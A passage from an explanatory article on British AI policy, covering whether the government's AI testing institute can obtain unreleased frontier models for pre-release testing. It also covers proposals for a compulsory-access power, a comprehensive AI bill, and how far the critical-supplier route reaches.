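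Access has since improved without a law. ITPro reports that the institute is again receiving major American models before release. Voluntary cooperation can recover quickly, but even if testing lapses for only a few weeks, a company could release a model that nobody outside has examined. A power to demand access would protect against that, but it might make companies more guarded with the institute's researchers, so Parliament could let a separate regulator issue the demands and leave the testing to the institute.

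Other proposals go well beyond frontier models. In June Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked ministers about the case for an AI law covering every sector (Parallel Parliament). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber security, which the government rejected, according to Mondaq. A comprehensive bill would also have to cover issues such as biased hiring software and facial recognition. Parliament could pass a short law on dangerous models much sooner, without first settling those arguments.

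### Is British testing still voluntary?

A developer can still refuse to give the institute an unreleased model. The October amendment does not change that by itself, because ministers would first have to consult industry and make regulations. But the power to make rules can affect how companies behave before any rules exist, because a company that refuses access now gives ministers a reason to make it compulsory. American officials put similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but with no published rules and no appeal. British regulations would at least be public, and companies could challenge them in court.

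The critical-supplier route is weaker for pre-release testing because it depends on British organisations using a developer's technology, and such testing is meant to examine a model before anyone relies on it. Mythos 5.1, reportedly open only to American organisations, might have had no British users. Ministers could perhaps still have reached it if Anthropic already counted as a supplier because of its older models. Unless the regulations state that a supplier's duties extend to unreleased models, the institute will still depend on an invitation to test the models it most needs to see.
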